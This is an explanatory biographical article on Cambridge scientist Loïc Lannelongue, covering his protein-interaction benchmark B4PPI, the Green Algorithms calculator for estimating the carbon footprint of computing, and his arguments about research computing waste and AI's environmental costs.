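# Loïc Lannelongue: from computational biology to measuring the carbon footprint of computing

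## Education and doctoral research on protein interactions

Loïc Lannelongue is a computational scientist at the University of Cambridge who studies the environmental impacts of computing. With Jason Grealey and Michael Inouye, he created Green Algorithms, an online calculator that estimates the greenhouse gas emissions of a computation. Research in fields from genetics to particle physics now depends on heavy computing, but until recently few of the scientists doing it had an estimate of its emissions.

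The carbon footprint of an activity is the total greenhouse gas emissions it causes. Because some gases warm the climate more than others, it is usually measured in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), the amount of carbon dioxide that would warm the climate as much as a given mix of gases. The conversion normally counts warming over 100 years. Lannelongue, Grealey and Inouye (2021) note in *Green Algorithms* that this convention is debated because it can misrepresent short-lived gases such as methane. Single scientific projects commonly reach tonnes of CO2e, according to the web page of the *Cambridge Sustainable Computing Lab*, the University of Cambridge group that Lannelongue now leads. The page gives 2 tonnes per person per year as the target for keeping global warming under 1.5°C.

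Much of this work runs on high-performance computing (HPC), meaning large shared clusters of processors, which most universities and institutes provide. In *Carbon footprint* (2022), Lannelongue wrote that HPC is attractive because a researcher with an ordinary laptop can use dozens of processors without buying or maintaining them. Users of XSEDE, an American network of shared research computers, consumed almost 9 billion hours of computing in 2020, roughly what a million processors would supply running continuously all year.

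### Training in Paris, Oxford and Cambridge

Lannelongue attended Lycée Saint-Louis, a Paris school that prepares students for the entrance examinations of the French grandes écoles, from 2013 to 2015. He then studied at ENSAE Paris, which specialises in statistics and economics, until 2017. His courses were mainly in mathematics and statistics, with some theoretical physics and economics. During these years he worked as a data science intern at Sidetrade, a software company in Paris, and at Amazon EU in Luxembourg.

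In 2017 he moved to the University of Oxford for an MSc in statistics and machine learning. For his thesis, supervised by Mihaela van der Schaar, who works on machine learning for medicine, he developed a Bayesian tree-based algorithm to predict how long patients would stay in hospital. A decision tree sorts patients using a series of questions about them, and a Bayesian method weighs many possible trees by their probability instead of using only one. Jesus College, Cambridge's *Dr Loïc Lannelongue* dates both the Oxford degree and his ENSAE master's to 2018.

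That year he began a PhD in health data science at Cambridge, in the Department of Public Health and Primary Care. The Medical Research Council, a British public funder, funded his studentship in data science and artificial intelligence. His supervisor was Michael Inouye, who had moved from biochemistry into genomics. According to the University of Cambridge, Inouye started analysing data from the draft human genome at 19 and spent several years on gene finding and protein structure. He received a doctorate in computational genomics in 2010 from Leiden University and the Wellcome Trust Sanger Institute near Cambridge, where he helped to analyse the first wave of genome-wide association studies, which search the DNA of many people for variants linked to disease. The University of Melbourne hired him in 2012. In 2017 the Baker Institute in Melbourne and the University of Cambridge recruited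 him to set up a single laboratory across both cities. Grealey worked in the Melbourne part of the laboratory. The group works on polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's risk of a disease, and on other methods that need large datasets and a lot of computing.

Lannelongue completed his doctorate in 2022. According to the University of Cambridge, it covered both machine learning tools that predict interactions between proteins and the carbon footprint of computational research. He was working on proteins when the question of emissions first occurred to him, and he began the footprint work midway through the doctorate, in early 2020. That work led to the Green Algorithms calculator and, with Inouye's support, grew to take up half of his working time, according to the University of Cambridge's *Big data's hidden cost* (2023).

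### Why protein interactions are hard to predict

A protein-protein interaction is physical contact between two proteins through which they carry out a biological function. Most processes in a cell depend on such contacts, so a map of them would help biologists trace the causes of disease and find drug targets. In *Protein-protein interaction networks and machine learning*, Lannelongue calculates that humans have about 20,000 verified proteins, which make some 200 million possible pairs. Laboratory methods cannot yet cover them all, so researchers train models on the known interactions to estimate how likely any other pair is to interact.

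Many machine learning models of protein interactions existed by the time Lannelongue started, but nobody could say with confidence which were good. Developers tested them on different data, some of it proprietary, and models with similar scores made very different predictions. In response, Lannelongue and Inouye (2024) introduced B4PPI in *Pitfalls of machine learning models for protein–protein interaction networks*. B4PPI is an open benchmark with fixed training and test data and a standard sheet for reporting results. Lannelongue had posted a first version of the paper as a preprint in February 2022.

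They took known interactions from IntAct, a database whose curators collect evidence from more than 20,000 publications. After discarding weak evidence, such as two proteins only being found in the same place, they had 78,229 interactions among 12,026 proteins.

A model also needs examples of pairs that do not interact, which are much harder to find. Negatome, a leading database of non-interacting pairs, holds only about 1,300. Some earlier developers had paired proteins from different parts of the cell, reasoning that these would never come into contact. This inflates the measured accuracy, because a model can do well just by learning where proteins are located. Lannelongue and Inouye preferred to pair proteins at random. A random pair is very unlikely to interact, since the 78,229 interactions in their dataset amount to about one in every 2,700 possible human pairs.

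Random pairing creates another problem, because a few proteins, called hubs, interact with a great many others, while most have only a few partners. In the IntAct data, the best-connected 20% of proteins took part in 94% of the interactions. The same proteins appeared in only 37% of pairs drawn uniformly at random, close to the 36% chance (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) that at least one of two random proteins comes from the top fifth. A model trained on such data can score well by predicting an interaction whenever a hub appears, without learning anything about why two particular proteins bind. On new pairs, most of its positive predictions would be wrong. Balanced sampling corrects this in training by including each protein among the negative examples in proportion to how often it appears among the positive ones. The pairs used for evaluation should still be representative, because users will apply the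 model to ordinary pairs.

Evidence from a separate group suggests that much of the field had this problem. In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) retrained published models after shuffling the interactions in the training data, which kept each protein's number of partners but made the partners biologically meaningless. Performance fell only slightly. They calculated that, on one commonly used human dataset, a model could reach about 93% accuracy by noting which proteins appeared almost always or almost never in interacting pairs, and guessing the rest.

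Overlap between the proteins in the training and test data also inflates scores. Each example is a pair, so a test pair can be new even if both of its proteins appeared in other pairs during training. Lannelongue and Inouye built two test sets. The first has 24,898 pairs, half of them interacting, and includes proteins kept out of training so that they could measure the effect of overlap. In the second, only 1% of pairs interact, which is closer to what biologists face in practice.

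### What the benchmark found

The researchers compared two kinds of model. The first uses functional genomic information about which biological processes a protein takes part in, where in the cell it is found, and in which tissues its gene is active. They turned these annotations into measures of similarity between the two proteins and fed them to a standard algorithm. The best-performing algorithm was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The second kind of model uses only the sequence of amino acids, the chemical units that make up a protein. For this they trained a Siamese neural network, in which two identical copies of a network each process one protein's sequence before the model compares the results.

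Their main score was the area under the precision-recall curve. A model gives each pair a probability of interacting, and its user chooses the cut-off above which a pair counts as a predicted interaction. Precision is the share of predicted interactions that are real, and recall is the share of real interactions that the model finds. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but usually lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall at every cut-off, and the area under it summarises performance in a single number. A perfect model scores 1. Random guessing scores the proportion of interacting pairs in the test set, which is 0.5 for the first one.

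| Result on the first test set | Sequence network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Same, both proteins also in training data | 0.75 | no marked change |
| Same, neither protein in training data | 0.62 | no marked change |
| Same, after training on yeast instead of human proteins | 0.52 | about the same |
| Training time | 70 minutes | 30 seconds |
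| Energy for training | 0.62 kWh | under 0.01 kWh |

The sequence network's overall score was higher than XGBoost's by a small but statistically significant margin, but this lead depended on proteins the network had seen in training. When neither protein had appeared in training, the network's score dropped to 0.62, below XGBoost's average. A network trained on yeast did little better than guessing on human proteins, while XGBoost performed almost as well on human proteins after the same training. Lannelongue and Inouye attribute this to the network's millions of parameters, which let it recognise individual proteins and memorise their interaction patterns. XGBoost relies on more general features, such as whether two proteins share a location or a biological process, which also apply to new proteins and other species.

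Hubs, the proteins with many interactions, explain much of the remaining difference between the models. The sequence network did better on interactions that involve hubs, and XGBoost did better on interactions between two sparsely connected proteins. Biologists have studied hubs heavily and annotated them with many processes, so a process shared by a hub and another protein is weak evidence that the two interact. The first test set favoured the sequence network because 70% of its interactions involved a hub. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to choosing a model for studying obscure proteins.

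The choice of algorithm mattered little once the annotations were in place. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability, trained in six seconds and made the same prediction as XGBoost for 93% of pairs. In yeast, the differences between algorithms were statistically significant but small, with scores from 0.71 to 0.73.

The study's authors acknowledge that IntAct leans towards well-studied proteins and that the comparison left out models that use the three-dimensional structure of proteins. The 0.62 also doesn't settle how much a sequence alone can reveal. When Bernett and colleagues separated training from test proteins and also minimised the similarity between their sequences, every model they tested fell to chance. Reim, Hartebrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction plateau*, did somewhat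 better on similarly strict data by using ESM-2, a large model that turns protein sequences into numerical descriptions. No design they tried exceeded an accuracy of 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. Their best model trained for over eight hours to reach 0.645, and a simpler one reached 0.633 in 41 minutes.

Progress since then has come largely from using protein structure. In *Computing the human interactome*, Zhang, Humphreys and colleagues (2025) combined predicted structures with evidence of proteins evolving together to screen 200 million human protein pairs. They predicted 18,316 interactions with an expected precision of 90%, which goes well beyond anything in the B4PPI comparison. Models that use biological annotations and need little computation are still useful, however. In *Proteome-wide in silico screening for human protein-protein interactions*, Schmid, Zhu and colleagues (2025)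 ranked all possible pairs with a fast classifier of this general kind. They then ran AlphaFold-Multimer, a structure predictor that needs much more computation, on only the top 1.6 million pairs, less than 1% of the total.

### The cost of a better score

The B4PPI benchmark also connects the two subjects of the doctorate. Its standard reporting sheet lists a model's accuracy next to the carbon footprint of training it, which Lannelongue and Inouye calculated with the Green Algorithms calculator. Training the sequence network emitted 22,000 times as much greenhouse gas as training XGBoost, and the network's main score was 0.03 higher.

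The network ran for 140 times as long as XGBoost, so the rest of the gap in energy use implies that it drew roughly 160 times as much power while running. Both footprints are small. At the world average of 475 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour that Lannelongue and colleagues had used in 2021, the network's 0.62 kWh comes to about 300 grams, or less than two kilometres in a European car. The ratio is so large mainly because XGBoost uses very little energy. But it covers a single training run, and the network's performance depended heavily on settings such as the number of layers, which take many more runs to tune.

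In their review *Environmental Impacts of Machine Learning Applications in Protein Science*, Lannelongue and Inouye (2023) found that AlphaFold and ESMFold, two large deep learning models that predict protein structure, can account for more than 100 tonnes of CO2e. At 2 tonnes per person, 100 tonnes is a year's allowance for 50 people.

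## How the Green Algorithms calculator began and how it works

At the start of 2020, Lannelongue was following the Australian bushfires on the news and hearing about them first-hand from Jason Grealey, his collaborator in Melbourne. A few months earlier, he had read about a study that compared the emissions from training an AI model to the lifetime emissions of five cars. According to the University of Cambridge, he began to wonder about the impact of his own work. He and Grealey planned a "two week project" as a break from their doctoral research, expecting to find an online calculator where they could enter their numbers.

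They found no existing method that was general enough. According to Lannelongue and colleagues, earlier methods either required researchers to monitor their own power consumption or covered only certain cases, such as machine learning, cloud services or programs written in Python. A geneticist running other software on a university cluster could not easily use any of them.

Grealey took an integrated master's in theoretical physics at the University of Edinburgh, then moved to the Baker Institute for a PhD. His doctoral research covered both deep learning for genomic prediction and the carbon footprint of computing, according to *Jason Grealey* from the Children's Medical Research Institute. He later joined that institute, in Australia, as a cancer data scientist. The Green Algorithms papers list him at the Baker Institute and La Trobe University during the project, but the University of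 Cambridge article places him at the University of Melbourne.

The calculator was online by 31 March 2020, when Inouye, Lannelongue and Grealey (2020) announced it in *Green Algorithms for Health Data Science*. They argued that scientists need data on their emissions before they can reduce them. For example, they estimated that if 1,000 researchers each ran a genome-wide association study on 100 traits, the computing would emit 290 tonnes of CO2e. A preprint followed in July 2020, with Lannelongue and Grealey as joint first authors, and the journal *Advanced Science* published the paper in May 2021.

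### What the five-cars figure measured

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) made the comparison with cars in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. They ran several language-processing models for up to a day each, sampled the processors' power draw, and multiplied it by the full training times reported by the models' developers. They estimated that training a large Transformer, a translation model whose design later language models share, emitted 192 pounds (87 kg) of CO2e per run.

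The press reported a much larger figure, 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of emissions. This was for a neural architecture search, in which a program tries out thousands of model designs to find a better one, and it was about 3,300 times the figure for a single training run. Developers run such searches occasionally and can reuse the winning design in many models. A June 2019 headline, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Training of AI models contributes to carbon emissions* (2019), nevertheless equated the emissions from training a single model with those of five cars. The average American car, including its fuel, accounts for 126,000 pounds.

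Strubell and colleagues' estimate was also far too high. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, recalculated the emissions of the search, which was run at Google. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that every candidate design was full-size, but the search used a smaller model and smaller batches of data. Correcting this cut the estimate from 284 tonnes to 15.2. Allowing for Google's faster chips and more efficient data centre cut it to 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the original.

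Most of Patterson's team worked at Google, and some had run the search, so they had an interest in a low number. However, the largest part of the correction rests on details that the search's developers had already published across several sections of their paper. Strubell also suggested improvements to the new study. Lannelongue and colleagues still cited 280 tonnes as the upper end of the range in May 2021, a month after the correction appeared. The episode still strengthens the case for their calculator, because outsiders had misjudged a computation that its own developers could have assessed at the time.

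### The formula

The calculator estimates how much energy a computation uses, then how much greenhouse gas the production of that energy emits:

C = t × (n_c × P_c × u_c + n_m × P_m) × PUE × CI × 0.001

The part in brackets is the power, in watts, that the processors and memory draw. The factor of 0.001 converts watts to kilowatts. The last column of the table gives the values for a particle physics simulation that Lannelongue and colleagues used as an example.

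| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| t | Running time in hours | 504 |
| n_c | Number of processor cores | 12 |
| P_c | Power draw per core, in watts | 10 |
| u_c | Share of the cores' capacity in use, from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| n_m | Memory available, in gigabytes | 10 |
| P_m | Power draw per gigabyte of memory, in watts | 0.3725 |
| PUE | Power usage effectiveness of the data centre | 1.67 |
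| CI | Carbon intensity, in grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour | 475 |
| C | Carbon footprint, in grams of CO2e | 49,465 |

A core is a part of a processor that can do its own calculations. Few users can measure how much power a core draws, so the calculator uses the chip's thermal design power. Manufacturers publish this rating, in watts, to show how much heat a cooling system must remove from the chip. The calculator divides the rating by the number of cores to get P_c. For a two-core chip rated at 50 W, P_c is 25 W. If the user doesn't know the usage factor, the calculator treats the cores as fully busy for the whole run.

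Memory's power draw, by contrast, depends mainly on how much memory is available to the job and only slightly on how much the program uses, because the system spreads data across all the memory slots and keeps every slot active. If a job requests 29 GB, its memory draws 10.8 W, as much as one core of a common desktop processor. Researchers who request extra memory "to be safe" therefore increase their footprint even if they never use it.

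Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total power a data centre draws divided by the power its computing equipment draws, so it accounts for cooling, lighting and losses in power delivery. The world average was 1.67 in 2019, while Google reported 1.10 for its own data centres. The calculator uses 1 for a laptop or desktop because there is no data centre to account for, but Lannelongue and colleagues caution that this value does not indicate efficiency.

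Carbon intensity is the amount of CO2e emitted to produce one kilowatt-hour of electricity in a given place. In the calculator's earlier data, it ranged from 12 grams in Switzerland, which relies mainly on hydropower, to 880 grams in Australia, which relies mainly on coal and gas. The calculator now uses 2024 data from Electricity Maps, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Green Algorithms*, and users can now enter their own value.

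The formula leaves out motherboards, whose power draw earlier research had found negligible, and storage, which draws roughly 0.001 W per gigabyte. The calculator converts the result into distances by car or plane, and into "tree-months", the number of months a mature tree would need to absorb the same amount of carbon dioxide. One tree-month is a little under a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

### A worked example

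The particle physics simulation modelled how radiation damages the DNA of a whole human genome. Each experiment ran for three weeks, or 504 hours, on 12 cores with 10 GB of memory. A draw of 10 W per core reproduces the published result:

- The cores draw 12 × 10 = 120 W and the memory draws 10 × 0.3725 = 3.7 W, for a total of 123.7 W.
- Over 504 hours this comes to 62.4 kWh, which a PUE of 1.67 raises to 104.1 kWh.
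- At the world average of 475 grams per kilowatt-hour, the footprint is 49,465 grams, or about 49 kg.

The processors account for 97% of the energy. Location affects emissions more than any hardware detail, since the same experiment would emit about 1.2 kg at Switzerland's carbon intensity and 92 kg at Australia's.

The physicists repeated the experiment at 11 energy levels. The calculator accounts for such repeats by multiplying the footprint of one run by a pragmatic scaling factor, which is the number of times a computation is run in practice. The footprint of all 11 runs is 544,115 grams, roughly the emissions of one passenger's economy flight from New York to San Francisco. A mature tree would take 49 years to absorb that much.

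In this case the scaling factor is a simple count, but in machine learning it is often a guess. Lannelongue and colleagues estimated a footprint of 754 kg for one training run of BERT, a Google language model. To account for tuning, they multiplied this by 100, a factor they called conservative, which gives 75 tonnes. But Strubell and colleagues found 4,789 training jobs over 172 days in the logs of one of their own projects, which raised the footprint to about 2,000 times that of a single model.

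Developers of the largest models, however, cannot afford many full runs and usually experiment on a smaller scale. Patterson and colleagues cite a project in which all the exploration used about as much computing as the final training, which corresponds to a factor of 2. Multiplying the footprint of a full-size run by the number of small trials would repeat the mistake behind the five-cars figure.

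### More cores and a better data centre

Two other estimates from the 2020 work show how an apparent improvement can raise emissions. Researchers often split a job across more cores to finish sooner. For a standard particle physics test, going up to 15 cores reduced both running time and emissions. Going from 15 to 60 cores quadrupled the number of cores but only halved the running time, so the footprint doubled from 238 to 481 grams.

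The 15-core run looks better partly because the formula includes only the cores assigned to a job and leaves out the other 45. That is reasonable on a shared cluster, where other people's jobs use those cores. If they would sit idle and still draw power, the advantage is smaller.

The second estimate was for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which planned to move its supercomputing from Reading, England, to Bologna, Italy. The new site had a better expected PUE (1.27 instead of 1.45), but Italy's carbon intensity was 33% higher than Britain's. Lannelongue and colleagues estimated that the move would raise emissions by 18%, from about 299 to 350 kg a day (their rounded inputs and daily totals give closer to 17%). They assumed that the new centre would use ordinary Italian grid electricity and would not reduce emissions in other ways. Errors in the hardware's estimated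 power draw cancel out in this comparison, so its accuracy depends on the PUE and carbon intensity figures.

### What the estimate leaves out

The calculator covers only the impacts of running the hardware (operational impacts). It excludes those of making and disposing of it (embodied impacts), which can be substantial. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue, 2023) reports that Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat put embodied emissions for BLOOM, a large language model, at about half those of training. Storing one terabyte for a year emits around 10 kg of CO2e, which also adds up in projects with large databases.

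The calculator's built-in carbon intensity values are averages, but actual carbon intensity changes from hour to hour. In South Australia it can range from 112 to 592 grams within a single day. For a researcher deciding whether to move a single job to another country, the right measure in principle is marginal carbon intensity, which reflects the power station that would meet the extra demand. That station often burns gas or another fossil fuel, so the marginal figure is usually higher than the average. It is also hard to estimate. For a permanent move, the average is appropriate because grid planners take the new demand into account.

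Thermal design power can overstate or understate how much power a chip draws. According to *A Beginner's Guide to Power and Energy Measurement and Estimation* (2024), it reflects worst-case conditions, and manufacturers define it differently. A lightly loaded chip will draw less than its rating. With hyperthreading, where each core handles two streams of instructions at once, Lannelongue and colleagues warn that a chip can draw double its rating. Their particle physics example ran 24 streams on 12 cores, so its footprint could be nearly twice the published figure.

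They defend these simplifications by arguing that a full life cycle assessment would be impractical at scale and would greatly reduce the number of people able to use the method. Their approach also needs no monitoring software and can be applied to past projects without rerunning them. In Advanced Science News' *Measuring computers' carbon footprint with “Green Algorithms”* (2021), Lannelongue said the team had reduced the inputs to a handful that scientists could easily find, and had published the code and data so that users could see where the results came from.

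### Comparisons with measured power

Patterson and colleagues tested the calculator in April 2021 against their own figures, which relied largely on measured power. Its estimates ranged from 0.91 to 2.42 times theirs, with a geometric mean of 1.48. It tended to overestimate partly because it uses each chip's thermal design power. Google's TPU v3 chips are rated at 450 W but drew 245 to 310 W on average, even including memory, fans and other parts of the system. Nvidia's V100, however, is rated at 300 W and drew about 330 W on the same basis.

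Default values can affect an estimate more than the hardware does. Lannelongue and colleagues had estimated a carbon footprint of 164 tonnes for Meena, a Google chatbot, but the Google team found 96. The original power estimate was almost right, at 288 kW against about 296 kW. Nearly all the excess came from using world averages for PUE (1.67) and carbon intensity (475 grams per kWh), when the actual data centre's values were 1.09 and 415 grams. A user who knows where a job ran can avoid most of this error.

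Bouza Heguerte and colleagues, including Lannelongue, compared seven estimation tools with wattmeters, which record the electricity a whole machine draws. They used three machines fitted with meters to train a neural network to remove noise from images. They entered the observed usage factors into Green Algorithms and left out PUE.

| Machine | Green Algorithms | Wattmeter |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster node with eight graphics processors | 1.15 kWh | 2.10 kWh |
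| Laboratory server with three | 0.48 kWh | 0.83 kWh |
| Personal computer with one | 0.37 kWh | 0.40 kWh |

The calculator's estimate was close to the metered energy use on the personal computer but only 55% to 58% of it on the larger machines. This is partly because Green Algorithms tries to isolate one job, while the meter covers the whole machine. In a shorter test, the cluster node used 280 Wh while training and 204 Wh over an equally long idle period. The meter's figure is more relevant for someone who has a machine to themselves, since no one else's jobs share the idle power.

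The result also depends heavily on the usage factor. On the cluster node, the graphics processors ran at only 14% of capacity, and the calculator estimated their consumption at 0.69 kWh. With its default of 100%, the estimate for these processors alone would have been nearly 5 kWh, more than twice what the meter recorded for the entire machine. Many users will have to accept that default because a graphics processor's usage factor is hard to find. CodeCarbon, a tool that runs alongside the code, did better on the same task, with estimates at 80% to 95% of the meter readings, but it has to be installed before the job starts.

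Other comparisons have also found errors that vary, so users cannot correct for them with one fixed adjustment. Jay, Ostapenco and colleagues (2023) tested several software tools against external power meters, and Bouza Heguerte and colleagues report that the gap between software and meter varied. Nextflow is a system for running scientific analyses, and its users can apply the Green Algorithms method. *Ichnos+* (2026) compared a Nextflow plugin's estimates with readings from energy counters built into the processors. The plugin tended to overestimate on a cluster in Glasgow and underestimate on one in Dublin. The researchers had added measured idle power to the plugin's estimates, which may explain some of the excess in Glasgow.

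An error of about a factor of two is tolerable for many purposes. It would barely affect the 22,000-fold difference between the two protein models in Lannelongue's doctoral research, or the choice between a Swiss and an Australian data centre. It is too large for ranking two similar programs on different hardware or verifying a 10% cut in an institution's emissions.

### Use of the calculator

In its first few months, people used the calculator a few dozen times a month, and Lannelongue thinks most of that use came from his own laboratory. By January 2023 it had more than 300 users a week, according to the University of Cambridge. In May 2024 Lannelongue and colleagues reported about 200 users a week and 24,000 in total, not counting people who apply the method through other software such as Nextflow.

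## What he argues about AI and wasteful computing

Lannelongue treats measurement as a means to an end, writing in *Green Algorithms, Green DiSC and GREENER principles*, a set of slides from July 2026, that "calculators are not the goal." He argues more broadly that scientists waste computing because it seems free to them, and that more efficient technology will not solve the problem unless people also watch how much they use. He has since made much the same case about the AI industry.

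### Why computing seems free

Research groups often have free access to their institution's HPC cluster. A new PhD student is "like a kid in a candy store", Lannelongue told the University of Cambridge in 2023. His usual example is hyperparameter tuning, in which a researcher repeatedly trains a model with different settings to find the ones that work best. Accuracy improves quickly at first, then more and more slowly, with no obvious point to stop. The researcher may leave the tuning running overnight for another half a percent of accuracy, since it costs nothing and nobody else is using the machines.

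In a 2025 Technology Networks interview, *Will Labs Wake Up to the Environmental Cost of Data Crunching?*, Lannelongue explained that universities keep computing very cheap to stay competitive with private research. "But because there's no cost, there's no incentive not to waste it," he added. Distance also contributes to waste. In his 2022 article on HPC, he wrote that a noisy computer in the corner of the room, unlike a remote data centre, reminds people that it needs power.

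By the calculator's formula, a 300 W graphics processor running for 12 hours in an average data centre emits about 2.9 kg of CO2e, as much as driving 16 km. The machine would cause some of those emissions even if it were idle, but the run adds to them. Lannelongue, Grealey and colleagues (2021), in *Ten simple rules to make your computing more environmentally sustainable*, note that a server can draw four times as much power when computing as when idle. But the lightly loaded cluster node in the wattmeter tests used only 37% more energy when training than when idle.

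Lannelongue supports this part of the argument with experience, including his own, rather than a measurement of how much computing researchers waste. He used to run multiple analyses just because he could. Now he asks himself whether he needs the extra memory or one more run to be safe. He says he wants to reduce waste without cutting research.

### What software and hardware choices change

The evidence that ordinary technical choices affect emissions is firmer. For *The Carbon Footprint of Bioinformatics* (2022), Grealey, Lannelongue and colleagues collected running times and hardware details from ten published comparisons of biological software, added some runs of their own, and entered the data into the Green Algorithms calculator.

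Their best-known result concerns a genome-wide association study of 500,000 people in UK Biobank, a British health database. The researchers compared two versions of BOLT-LMM, a program for such studies, by analysing one trait, such as a disease or a blood measurement. Version 1.0 took 224 hours and emitted 17.29 kg of CO2e. Version 2.3 took 61 hours and emitted 4.70 kg, a reduction of 73%. The program analyses each trait separately, so analysing 1,000 traits would emit 17.3 tonnes with the old version and 4.7 tonnes with the new one. The University of Cambridge equates the larger figure to 346 flights between Paris and London.

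The 73% figure is more reliable than the 17.3 tonnes. Both versions used the same amount of memory, and the researchers assumed the same data centre and electricity for each, so errors in those assumptions cancel out in the percentage but directly affect the total. At the British carbon intensity in the same study (253 grams per kilowatt-hour, against a world average of 475), the total would be about 9.2 tonnes.

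Some differences between programs were much larger. Four programs that match human RNA sequences to the genome all found a high proportion of the correct matches, but the largest carbon footprint, Novoalign's, was about 180 times the smallest. The extra computing can be worthwhile, however. On RNA from the malaria parasite, Novoalign again had the largest footprint but performed significantly better than the three most-cited programs.

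Faster hardware had mixed effects. Most of the examples below come from phylogenetics, which reconstructs how species or viruses evolved from their genetic sequences.

| Change | Running time | Carbon footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal evolution model, from 1 core to 2 | −46% | +4% |
| Same model, from 1 core to 12 | −86% | +57% |
| Same model, from 12 cores to a graphics processor | −92% | −84% |
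| Model of Ebola's geographic spread, from 2 cores to 10 | −5% | about 4 times as high |
| Same model, from 2 cores to a graphics processor | −83% | +84% |
| Mapping of genetic effects on gene activity, from ordinary cores to a graphics processor with different software | −99.99% | −99% |

As a rule of thumb, Grealey and colleagues say that a graphics processor rated at 300 W must finish a job 2.5 times faster than a 120 W conventional processor to match its emissions.

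The study did not cover AI, and most of its figures are for a single run. Its authors think real emissions are probably orders of magnitude higher, because researchers repeat analyses with many adjustments, but they did not measure this. Lannelongue also told Technology Networks that scientists who use long chains of programs hesitate to update one in case they have to change the others too.

### The rebound effect

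A rebound effect is growth in use that cancels some or all of the savings from greater efficiency. Lannelongue told the University of Cambridge that when a tool becomes ten times as efficient, scientists use it 100 times as much. Total energy use is then ten times what it was, even though each use takes a tenth of the energy. A tenfold increase in use would cancel the savings exactly. A group that upgraded BOLT-LMM and then studied 3.7 times as many traits would be back to its original emissions.

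His figures are illustrative rather than measured. A plausible mechanism, given in the 2021 rules, is that researchers who get a faster program think of larger questions or fit more analyses into the same time. Lannelongue doesn't consider this bad in itself, and has called it "how innovation works". He argues that institutions must track total energy use, because a more efficient program does not guarantee a lower total.

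At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, representatives of leading AI and computing firms told Lannelongue that efficiency gains would eventually bring AI's energy use down. "It's completely delusional," he told Technology Networks. He pointed out that data centres and hardware have been getting more efficient for two decades while the sector's energy use and emissions have kept rising.

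That record counts against the companies' prediction, but it does not show that efficiency caused the growth. Demand for computing would have grown for other reasons too. To isolate the effect of efficiency, researchers would need to know how much people would have computed without the improvements.

### What he asks researchers and institutions to do

The ten simple rules of 2021 are mainly for individual scientists and software developers. They fall into four groups by what they change:

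- Decisions about projects: calculate the carbon footprint of your work (rule 1) and include it in the cost-benefit analysis before starting (rule 2).
- Equipment and location: keep, repair and reuse devices (rule 3), choose your computing facility (rule 4) and choose your hardware carefully (rule 5).
- Software and analysis: make code more efficient (rule 6), avoid needless repeat runs (rule 7), and publish the hardware requirements and footprint of new software (rule 8).
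- Remaining emissions: watch for rebound effects (rule 9) and offset what is left (rule 10).

Rule 4, on choosing where to run computations, can make the largest difference. Grealey and colleagues estimated that running a 100-trait study on Google's servers in Britain instead of in an average Australian data centre would cut its emissions by 81%, or 705 kg. For rule 7, Lannelongue and colleagues recommend testing on small datasets, saving intermediate results in case a job fails, and trying random combinations of settings instead of every possible one. They treat offsetting as a last step because its benefits are disputed.

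If researchers waste computing because they don't pay for it, the obvious remedy is to charge them, but that isn't one of the ten rules. The rules rely instead on scientists changing their behaviour once they know their footprint, an assumption that Lannelongue's group is now testing in a trial called E-SCOUT.

The GREENER principles, which Lannelongue and colleagues published in *Nature Computational Science* in June 2023, give institutions and funders a larger role. The University of Cambridge describes what each letter covers:

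- Governance: institutions should consider the impacts of both making and running hardware when they buy it.
- Responsibility: everyone involved has a part, from heads of research groups to the technical staff of computing centres. Funders could require footprint estimates in grant applications.
- Estimation: scientists should estimate and report the energy use of their own projects, which helps to correct the impression that computing is unlimited.
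- Energy and embodied impacts: research organisations should reduce the carbon intensity of their electricity, the impacts of manufacturing, and the storage of duplicate datasets.
- New collaborations: institutions should cooperate so that access to low-carbon computing is fair, including for researchers in poorer countries.
- Education: universities should include sustainability in computing courses.
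- Research: funders should invest in greener computing. R and Python, two of the languages scientists use most, are among the least energy-efficient, so research groups also need trained software engineers.

### AI's hardware, water and materials

In his 2022 article, Lannelongue warned that AI "may be the tree that hides the forest", because genetics, physics and astronomy also rely on heavy computing. By July 2026, he was using AI examples to introduce the whole subject. His slides present carbon as one of several environmental problems and separate the embodied impacts of hardware from the operational ones.

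For embodied impacts, the slides cite *From FLOPs to Footprints* (2025) by Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, who estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 required up to 8,800 graphics processors containing 7 tonnes of toxic elements. That is about 0.8 kg per processor. The slides also show Baotou, a centre of rare-earth processing in northern China. According to the 2021 rules, informal recycling of electronic waste also pollutes air, soil and water, often in low- and middle-income countries.

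Whether manufacturing or electricity use contributes more to the carbon footprint depends on the equipment. For laptops and phones, 70% to 80% of the footprint comes from production, so keeping a device longer usually saves more carbon than buying an efficient new one. AI servers are used much more intensively, and Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) identifies electricity as the main source of emissions for one large language model, although manufacturing also made up a significant share.

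That model, Mistral Large 2 from the French company Mistral AI, is also the main AI example in Lannelongue's slides. The slides list the impact of "training" it over 18 months as 20,400 tonnes of CO2e, 281,000 cubic metres of water and 660 kg of antimony equivalent. The last figure measures the depletion of scarce resources relative to the metal antimony and corresponds to mining about 280 kg of gold.

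The numbers match Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), but the description is doubtful. Mistral AI lists them under the footprint of training, then says the model had generated these impacts by January 2025 "after 18 months of usage". Carbone 4, the consultancy that did the assessment, says it covered hardware manufacturing, training and use. The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* also describes the total as training plus 18 months of operation. Mistral released Large 2 only in July 2024, so the 18 months cannot all be public use and probably include development. It is safest to read the 20,400 tonnes as covering the model's life up to January 2025, with training alone emitting less.

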